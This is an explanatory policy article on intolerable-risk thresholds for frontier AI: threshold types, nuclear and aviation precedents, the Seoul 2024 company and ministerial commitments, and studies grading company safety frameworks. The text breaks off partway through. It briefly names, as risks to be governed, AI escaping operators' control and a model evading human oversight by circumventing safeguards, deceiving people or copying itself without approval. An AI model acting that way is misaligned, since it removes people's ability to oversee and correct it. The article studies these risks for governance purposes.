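# Intolerable-risk thresholds for frontier AI: commitments, proposals and laws since 2023

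## What a risk threshold is and how AI policy came to want one

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much risk an organisation or regulator will accept from an activity. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits for decades. The idea entered AI policy around 2023 and was applied to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The concern is that such a system could cause severe harm, for example by helping terrorists acquire a biological weapon, helping criminals attack critical infrastructure, or escaping its operators' control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out the point at which risks like these would be "deemed intolerable". An intolerable risk is one that a company or society will not accept, so the activity must stop unless someone reduces the risk.

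Whether a company has kept such a promise depends on what counts as specifying a threshold, and people use the word "threshold" for several different things.

### Four kinds of threshold

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term **risk threshold** only for a limit on both. Its AI example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper leaves X and Y open, and choosing them is most of the difficulty in setting a threshold.

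A **capability threshold** is a limit on what a model can do. Crossing it triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might decide not to release a model without extra protections if it can guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon. That rule doesn't include a probability of harm. How much risk the capability creates depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want the weapon, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk. The same capability is a bigger risk in a model anyone can download than in one offered only to vetted laboratories.

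A **harm threshold** is an amount of damage, such as a number of deaths or dollars, with no numerical probability. An example is a rule against releasing any model that "could contribute to a thousand deaths". The word "could" sets no minimum probability. If even a tiny chance counts, the rule forbids nearly every release. Otherwise, the company decides what is likely enough to count, and outsiders have no way to know how likely that is.

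A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early in a project, but compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

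(A red line is something else again. It prohibits a behaviour or a use of AI outright, whatever the estimated risk.)

Company documents also use several terms for measuring risk, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some group attempts a particular attack. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with help from a new model. A step-by-step account like this of how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step where possible, is a *risk model*. The increase from 1% to 3% reflects the new model's *uplift*, how much it improves a person's ability to do something compared with other tools. Multiplying the probabilities gives a yearly chance of a successful attack of 0.1% without the new model and 0.3% with it. The difference, 0.2 percentage points, is the *marginal risk*, the risk that the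 new model adds to a stated baseline. Now suppose the company adds mitigations (measures that lower risk, such as safeguards against misuse) that cut the success rate to 1.5%. The risk that remains, 0.15% a year, is the *residual risk*, and the marginal risk falls to 0.05 percentage points.

Marginal risk can mislead because it depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use quite different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A company that compares its model with a rival's latest release can truthfully report almost no marginal risk while total risk rises year after year. Older safety-critical industries mostly judge residual risk against fixed criteria instead.

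### How aviation and nuclear regulators write a limit

For US aviation, Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the probability of failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion (1 × 10⁻⁹) per flight-hour. One in a billion per flight, or per aircraft per year, would be a different limit. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year exactly at the FAA's limit would have one such failure about every hundred years on average.

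Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and inspectors will generally not press for further improvements. Most nuclear activities fall between the two, in the region ONR calls tolerable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable": people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can. The word "intolerable" in the Seoul promise therefore corresponds to the upper British limit.

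In the AI literature, Koessler and colleagues give these two numbers in the wrong unit, per "plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the mistake. The regulator's own text, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), applies the limits to the yearly risk of death to "a person off the site, from accidents at the site". This is the hypothetical person whom the analysis finds to be most at risk, and the risk is summed over every potential accident at every facility on the site.

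The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to the whole site. ONR calculates that a single facility that only just meets its separate per-facility limits would expose someone outside the fence to a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the site limit. If the 1 in 10,000 limit applied to each facility instead, someone living next to a site with five of them could face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000.

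Besides that pair of numbers, the regulator sets limits for each facility that require accidents to be rarer the larger the dose of radiation they could give someone off the site. The upper limit is one accident a year for doses of 0.1 to 1 millisievert, and it falls tenfold with each higher dose band, to one in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, puts the unacceptable level at 1 in 100,000 a year for a site, and the level below which inspectors need not focus at 1 in 10 million. This is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to what people fear from frontier AI, since it concerns one event with many victims. The draft also renames the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", but keeps the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.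 The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date of the final version.

Apart from certain legal limits on radiation doses, ONR describes its numbers as policy guidance for inspectors. The legal duty is to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For high risks, ONR takes a factor of ten as its starting point for "grossly". The duty applies at every level of risk, including below the lower limit. When a site exceeds the upper limit, ONR considers shutting the facility down or curtailing the activity, though some facilities, such as stores of hazardous material, would be no safer if shut down. The operator may carry on only if it can show that no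 further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and ONR will want a plan for the longer term.

Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four regulated industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations. They conclude that numerical thresholds play a smaller role in British nuclear regulation than in American. By their account, the US regulator requires operators to demonstrate that the risk of damage to the reactor core stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This limits the frequency of an event in a machine rather than the risk to a person, so it is not equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 limit on individual risk.

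Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not use numerical risk estimates for security decisions. It reasons that a security threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" who acts deliberately and plans ahead, and that such behaviour is harder to estimate numerically than many safety problems. Instead, it makes a qualitative judgement from the state's assessment of current threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of targets, and the possible consequences. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about misuse by terrorists and criminals, which is a security problem in this sense. The nuclear precedent is therefore good evidence that regulators can quantify the risk of accidents, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for misuse.

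### The four-part test

For all their differences, the aviation and nuclear limits have four ingredients in common. Together these make a test for any AI threshold:

1. **A size of harm.** This can be deaths or dollars, or an event whose seriousness nobody disputes, like an aircraft that can no longer land safely.
2. **A numerical probability.** "Unlikely" and "low" do not count.
3. **A period and a unit.** The period might be a year or a flight-hour. The unit is the thing that carries the risk: a person, a site, a model, a company.
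4. **A decision that depends on the result.** Something has to happen, or not happen, when the estimate comes out on the wrong side of the limit.

A threshold with all four is a *quantified acceptable-risk level*.

The aviation limit passes. The harm is a failure that prevents safe flight and landing, the probability is one in a billion, the period and unit are an hour of flight, and the decision is whether the regulator certifies the aircraft's design. The British limit for the public also passes, but only barely on the decision, because a regulator that "considers" closing a site may still leave it open.

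A threshold that a model crosses when it "significantly increases risk" does not specify which harm it covers, or how much of it. It gives no number for "significantly" and leaves unclear whether the increase is per year or over the model's lifetime, and whether it comes from this one model or from everything the company sells. It also has no decision attached. Adding one ("and then we will not release it") would supply the fourth part but leave the other three undefined. Two careful people at the same company could look at the same test results, disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and have no way to settle the disagreement.

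A threshold can also look fairly rigorous, with a size of harm and a probability, but fail because it gives no time period. With its blanks filled in, the cybercrime example might be that the likelihood of criminals using the system to cause $1 billion of damage must not rise by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that limit applies to each year, the rule allows roughly ten times as much added risk over a decade as it would if the limit applied to the whole decade. The nuclear figures show how easily even specialists lose a detail like this.

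A limit can pass this test and still be a bad one. A company could pass all four parts by announcing that it would tolerate a one in ten chance per year of a million deaths from its models and would stop above that. A capability threshold fails the test but may still be a sensible precaution. The test only separates limits that an outsider could in principle check and argue about from limits that leave the amount of risk unstated. Risk thresholds can also be unquantified (Koessler and colleagues give the example "only proceed if risk is deemed low"), but these appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

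### The steps of 2023

AI policy assembled its version of the idea over about twelve months, from several directions.

The first step came in January 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, published its AI Risk Management Framework. This voluntary guide recommended that organisations that build or use AI define their "risk tolerance", the amount of risk they are willing to accept. An organisation that deploys a system has accepted some risk, whether or not it has worked out how much. But Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in the framework on how to define a tolerance or what to do with one.

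In September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. This was an early example of what people now call a safety framework, a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The new element was a conditional commitment, which matched specific model capabilities to specific safety measures ahead of time, so that reaching a capability would trigger the matching measure. This met, or nearly met, the fourth part of the test. The other parts were less developed. In the passage that Koessler and colleagues quote, Anthropic committed to looking for capability improvements that "would significantly increase the risk (...) past an unacceptable threshold". The wording presupposes an unacceptable level of risk, but the passage gives no number for it. Koessler and colleagues also note, citing Anthropic, that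 at least one company planned to take likelihood into account in future.

In October 2023, the British government's policy paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* recommended that companies use risk thresholds as part of "responsible capability scaling", the practice Anthropic's policy had just named. The guidance was again high-level and nonbinding, but the government was asking for limits on risk, while companies had so far volunteered limits on capabilities.

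The paper appeared just before the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. The declaration contained no threshold, but it mattered politically because governments, including those of the United States and China, had jointly acknowledged severe risk from frontier models. The meeting also began a series of summits, which continued in Seoul six months later.

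In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in several areas of danger, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. After mitigations, a model had to score "medium" or below for OpenAI to release it, and "high" or below for OpenAI to develop it further. This decision rule was clearer than any before it, and it rested on something like residual risk. OpenAI called the grades risk thresholds, but it defined them by what a model could do, without specifying a likelihood or severity of harm, so Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds.

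The confusion over names reflects a gap in the companies' policies. When Koessler and colleagues reviewed those policies in 2024, they found that developers mostly asked whether a capability *might* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to. They found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that frontier AI developers still usually used capability thresholds to decide how much risk was acceptable.

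## The companies' promise at Seoul and what they delivered

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first policies on their own initiative. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, they and fourteen other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a similar policy. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

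Their joint text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is short. Its wording left room for much of what the companies later did and failed to do.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, contains eight voluntary commitments. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

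The second commitment is the one about thresholds. Companies will set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will also:

- assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
- define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate";
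- keep them in line with international agreements that those governments have joined;
- explain how they decided on them;
- give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

Under the third commitment, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. Under the fourth, they promise to develop and deploy a model further only "if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can keep the risks that low, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. The promise covers development as well as release, so a company can't satisfy it just by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

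A note at the end lets companies define a threshold by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors". The only condition is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The note doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check, using tests nobody else has seen, would arguably qualify.

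The choice of definition changes what the fourth commitment means. In the invented attack from the first section, safeguards cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.3% to 0.15%. A company with a risk threshold of 0.2% a year would be over its limit before the safeguards and under it afterwards, so keeping residual risk "below the thresholds" has a plain meaning. The phrase has no plain meaning for a capability threshold. If a model can guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon, filters and account checks may stop the novice from using that ability, but the model still has it and so remains past the threshold. The company then also needs a standard for when its safeguards are good enough. The third commitment covers how companies will pick safeguards but doesn't include such a standard.

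Against the four-part test, the Seoul text supplies a decision (do not develop or deploy) and part of the third ingredient, the unit ("a model or system"). It does not define "severe" or give a probability or a period. The choice of unit also matters, as it does in ONR's limits for single facilities and whole sites. A company could run ten models that are each just below its limit and expose the public to nearly ten times that risk.

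Each company also decides for itself what is intolerable. Home governments may have a say, but only "as appropriate", and the company assesses whether residual risk is low enough. The commitments don't require signatories to set the same limit or to make their thresholds interoperable. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement but added that "thresholds need to be interoperable".

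A reasonable case for this looseness is that in 2024 there was no agreed method for estimating these risks, and a rigid definition might have locked in a bad one. The signatories wrote in the preamble that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publicly explain what changed and why. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, said the company particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

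The lack of any penalty for breaking the promise is harder to defend. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Four developers had already agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported that by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the British government's AI safety institute that access. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul promise but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

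### Who published a framework

The list of signatories grew to twenty just before the deadline. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, that added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

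METR, a non-profit that researches the risks of frontier models, keeps a public list of the frameworks. It is not a neutral source, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. An early-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had eleven entries, including a draft from xAI. By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, presumably because Nvidia's had been added. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates xAI's final version to 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

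METR's list from late 2025 accounts for all twenty signatories. Combined with the earlier version, it gives this record:

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework, by the Paris deadline or within weeks of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A framework, but late | Nvidia (probably by March 2025), xAI (draft in February 2025, final version in August) |
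| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Six or eight of the twenty signatories defaulted, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are counted as having kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses the stricter count of eight and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The other defaulters include Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. On the day Inflection signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but METR's late-2025 list still had none from Inflection.

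At least one of the six still had no published framework by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none. It also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. The evidence on the other four is METR's list from late 2025, and one of them may have published a framework since.

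The companies had promised more than to publish a document. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the sixteen had published no framework for severe risks, so at least four had published one and still fallen short. Midas named Meta and xAI among the ten. It gave six F grades, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades are one advocacy group's opinion, and Midas produced them within days of several of the documents being published. More systematic gradings have since produced similar findings about the thresholds.

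### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed of these is a study of December 2025, later updated, in which researchers graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings that each count for a quarter of the total:

- risk identification (which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm);
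- risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk it accepts, and how it would know that it had reached the limit);
- risk treatment (its safeguards and its checks on them);
- risk governance (who decides, who can object and who audits).

Within each heading the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They scored every criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) through 25% (partly addressed) and 50% (moderately addressed) to 100%. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, and two more then checked all the results for consistency.

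The second heading is closest to the thresholds promised at Seoul. One of its items, "setting a risk tolerance", covers whether a company has stated a tolerance and how it chose that tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | below 10% |
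| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | below 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | below 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | below 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | below 10% |

OpenAI's 16% combines separate marks for describing a risk tolerance in words, for stating it as a severity and a probability, and for the process of choosing it, so it doesn't measure progress towards a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI scored at least 50% for the description in words. It received 10% for severity and probability because it defines severe harm in figures (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage). The researchers could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Almost every company scored zero for the process. In terms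 of the four-part test, OpenAI earned credit for specifying a size of harm but none for a probability.

Meta did better because it names, for each area of danger, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI quantifies harm from misuse in deaths and dollars, but doesn't state how much risk of loss of control it would tolerate. None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, though any of them could have done so quickly, with numbers of its own choosing. As an example of what they were looking for, the researchers gave a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

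Anthropic came first overall but scored below 10% on risk tolerance, behind xAI, which came eighth or ninth overall. Anthropic's lead came from governance and safeguards, such as a named officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. A buyer or regulator therefore can't tell from the overall ranking which company had the clearest limits.

The signatories scored near zero for process, although they had promised at Seoul to take input from trusted actors and to explain how they decided on their thresholds. The study found almost no sign in the frameworks that companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got the best mark, 10%, for referring to relevant research and to information shared in industry forums. A company might have consulted its government privately, and the study's criterion concerns risk tolerances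 rather than thresholds of every kind. But a private consultation wouldn't provide the explanation that the Seoul text calls for alongside the thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on the fourth commitment, the promise to stop, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. All four promises were limited. OpenAI, for example, committed to halting development at its most serious capability level but said nothing about withdrawing a model already in use, and xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

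The researchers based these percentages only on the written frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices and a thin document would score badly, and one that made good promises and ignored them would score well. They also checked whether a commitment exists more than whether it is any good, so a company could gain marks for a precise threshold set far too high. The group behind the study disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Even so, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a numerical risk tolerance, because anyone can search the twelve public documents for one.

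The more serious objection is that the study holds a young industry to standards that older ones took decades to develop. To test what was feasible, the researchers imagined a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that companies could fix much of their governance by copying each other, but there may not yet be a mature practice to copy for setting and measuring risk limits.

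That excuses some of the low marks. Measuring the risk from a model is an unsolved problem, and a limit that nobody can measure against would arguably fail the Seoul condition that a breach should be possible to assess. Companies therefore have a respectable reason to use capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. But how much risk to accept is a choice, and a company could state the amount, admit that its estimates are rough, and explain why it thinks its capability thresholds keep the risk below that level. The study found that no company had justified its thresholds by showing that they would keep residual risk within a stated tolerance.

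### Later grades and weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their marks. Unlike the December study, the index has no fixed weights for its criteria, so each expert decides what matters most. Both use the same four headings for safety frameworks and draw on evidence from the same research group, so their findings aren't independent when they agree.

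The grades for safety frameworks alone moved in both directions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, and Meta and xAI a D+. By July, Anthropic had risen to B- and Meta to C-, OpenAI was still at C+, and Google DeepMind had fallen to C and xAI to D. Z.ai, which had published no framework, got a D- both times, a rating the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. Mistral, new to the index, got an F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. Mistral and xAI didn't, and it was the first time xAI had not answered since the index began.

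The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 advice on thresholds was close to what the earlier study implied. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It found no procedure at xAI that connected a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. If that is right, xAI's framework lacks the only part of the four-part test that the Seoul text supplies.

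Companies have also revised their frameworks, which the preamble permits if they explain the changes. Anthropic has revised its framework most often, with nine versions from September 2023 onwards listed on METR's *Published company policies*. The December study compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that several commitments had become vaguer or more discretionary without a stated reason. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its reasoning at length when it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026.

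According to the July index's review panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic's framework grade rose over the same months. Because that grade also covers how a company identifies risks, applies safeguards and organises oversight, a company can raise its grade while withdrawing the pledge that makes its thresholds binding.

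Whether such a withdrawal breaks the Seoul commitments depends on which part of the text takes priority. The fourth commitment has no exception for competition, so on a plain reading, a company that reserves the right to continue past its threshold because a rival is close behind has withdrawn its promise. The company could answer that the preamble allows approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the fourth commitment, to evolve, and that it gave its reasons in public. On that reading, a signatory could abandon any of the eight commitments by explaining why. The British government evidently thought it had secured something stronger, since its May 2024 announcement put the promise not to develop or deploy models past the threshold among its three headline points.

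## The governments' promise at Seoul and the summits that followed

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union promised in Seoul to work with companies and outside experts to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI becomes severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Officials and researchers did a fair amount of work on the question over the next nine months but didn't produce a shared threshold, and the governments that met in Paris left the subject out of their declaration.

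### What the ministers signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as were France and India, which would host the next two summits. China did not sign. Its officials took part in that day's safety discussions in Seoul, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason why China didn't sign. The Chinese developer Zhipu had promised to set thresholds when it signed the companies' commitments a day earlier, but its government did not promise to help identify any.

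In paragraph 1.2, the ministers acknowledge that they share a role with companies, civil society and academia in identifying the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. In paragraph W3, they "plan to collaborate" on identifying these thresholds and on defining the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This wording is very cautious, because it commits no government to adopting anything and a government could claim to have done what it planned after minimal participation.

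The ministers also wanted to identify the point at which risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", which differs from a limit on tolerable risk because it describes a model before anyone has made it safer. In the invented example from the first section, a model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack to 0.3%, and safeguards bring it down to 0.15%. If the ministers had agreed that 0.2% a year was severe, the company would know that its model needed safeguards. It wouldn't know whether 0.15% was good enough, or whether it had to withhold the model if the safeguards barely worked and left the risk at 0.29%. The word "appropriate" might mean that the remaining risk has to fall below the threshold, but the ministers didn't write that, and they attached no consequence to staying above it.

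The companies' text is also conditional on mitigations, but the companies promised to stop if they could not keep residual risk below their thresholds. The ministers' statement contains no similar promise. In the press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The same release announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds for frontier AI development and deployment". That goes further than the text the ministers signed, which doesn't call the thresholds shared or tie them to permission to develop or deploy.

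The statement is more specific about which capabilities could create severe risk. In paragraph 1.3 the ministers name the capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. In paragraph 1.4 they name a capability or propensity to evade human oversight. A model might do this by circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" widens the second description to cover a model's tendency to evade oversight as well as its ability to do so.

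Both descriptions are early drafts of capability thresholds, and "meaningfully" in the first is as imprecise as "significantly" was in the company policies of 2023. The ministers did not name cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, though they didn't present the two capabilities as a complete list. Measured against the four-part test, the statement identifies kinds of harm but gives no size, probability, period or decision. That is forgivable in a promise to look for thresholds, but it left those details to the follow-up.

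### The OECD's survey

Two months later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a public consultation, to which 45 people responded. In *Seeking your views*, the OECD asked, among other things, how far "AI risk thresholds based on compute power" were appropriate and what should be required of systems that exceed a threshold. The OECD was thus using "risk threshold" for almost any kind of trigger, including compute, which is not a measure of risk.

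The OECD also ran a larger expert survey in September and October 2024 with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. Most of those invited came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were external AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average scores below are for the statements most relevant to a limit for intolerable risk.

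| Statement or question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a risk threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
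| Should exceeding a risk threshold strictly rule out deployment? | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly wanted a level of unacceptable risk to be set and to inform deployment decisions. They were much less sure that it should be a number. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that it should, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. They also had no collective view on whether a system over the limit must stay off the market. The average answer was zero, which more likely reflects lukewarm opinion than two opposing camps, because the statement was not among the five on which answers varied most. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lukewarm response mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk.

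The combination is still odd, because an unacceptable risk seems to leave nothing to decide about deployment. Most likely, the experts accepted the idea of a limit but didn't trust anyone's estimate of which side of it a model was on. Their most popular response to an exceeded risk threshold (1.49) was for the company to scrutinise the system further before deploying it. That is a weaker response than the one the companies had promised in Seoul.

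The experts gave mild support to choosing the level by expert opinion, by limits from other industries, and by cost-benefit analysis (all about 0.6). They were indifferent to inferring it from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. They more strongly supported two features of British nuclear regulation: a second, lower level below which risk is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty between the two levels to add mitigations unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90).

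The sharpest split was between private-sector experts and everyone else. Private-sector experts were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, so that a model with a given capability would probably pose an unacceptable level of risk (an average of −0.08 against 0.70). This link would let an outsider ask whether a company's capability threshold is in the right place. Private-sector experts were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents who gave a sector worked in the private sector, so the private-sector averages are based on a few dozen people at most.

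In the public consultation, 13 of the 45 participants discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twenty-six participants argued that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have suggested that they are. For the ministers' purposes, the bigger limitation is that none of the 98 statements proposed a figure for experts to accept or reject. The statements covered the form a threshold should take, who should set it and what should follow from it. The results show that experts wanted different limits for different harms (1.22), but not whether they thought the limit for, say, mass-casualty attacks should be one in a thousand a year or one in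 a million.

### Two meetings in San Francisco

Two meetings took place back to back in San Francisco in November 2024. The first, on 20 and 21 November, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together the government bodies that test advanced models. NIST's fact sheet, *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All ten had signed the ministers' statement in May, so the network was the obvious group to write the proposals.

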